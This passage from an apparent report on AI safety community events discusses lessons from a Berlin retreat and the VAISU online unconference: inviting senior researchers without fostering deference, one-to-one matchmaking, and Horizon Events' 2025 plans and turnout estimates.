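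They also wanted to invite more senior researchers. Wache reached the same conclusion about Berlin, where about half the participants were students, and planned to approach AI safety institutions directly next time. Senior researchers can give newcomers better feedback and know about more opportunities, but their presence can also make others less willing to disagree or ask questions. Wache thought people found both easier without a divide between speakers and participants, and that they defer more to anyone labelled as experienced. Organisers could avoid some of this deference by inviting senior people as ordinary participants and not building the programme around them. VAISU has not published a breakdown of its participants by experience, so it is hard to say how short of senior researchers the 2024 edition was.

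The remaining lesson was to improve the matchmaking, which had suffered because the registration form collected too little information. Better software could help, but the Berlin organisers used a simpler method. They reserved several time slots for one-to-one conversations and encouraged people to prioritise these over sessions. Many participants called the conversations the most valuable part of the retreat. An online event could do the same with almost no extra resources, even if it paired people at random. Wache described networking as "relatively hits-based", meaning that most new contacts make little difference and a few make a great deal. If so, participants benefit from many short conversations as well as a few well-chosen ones.

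Horizon Events built some of these lessons into its plan for a successor in 2025, a three-day online unconference with an app for proposing and reviewing sessions, voting on the schedule and matching participants. It aimed for more than 500 relevant registrants, but registrations are a poor target because so few of the 400 registrants in 2024 took part. At the same turnout, 500 registrants would mean only 75 to 125 active participants, while 400 registrants would mean 160 if 40% took part.
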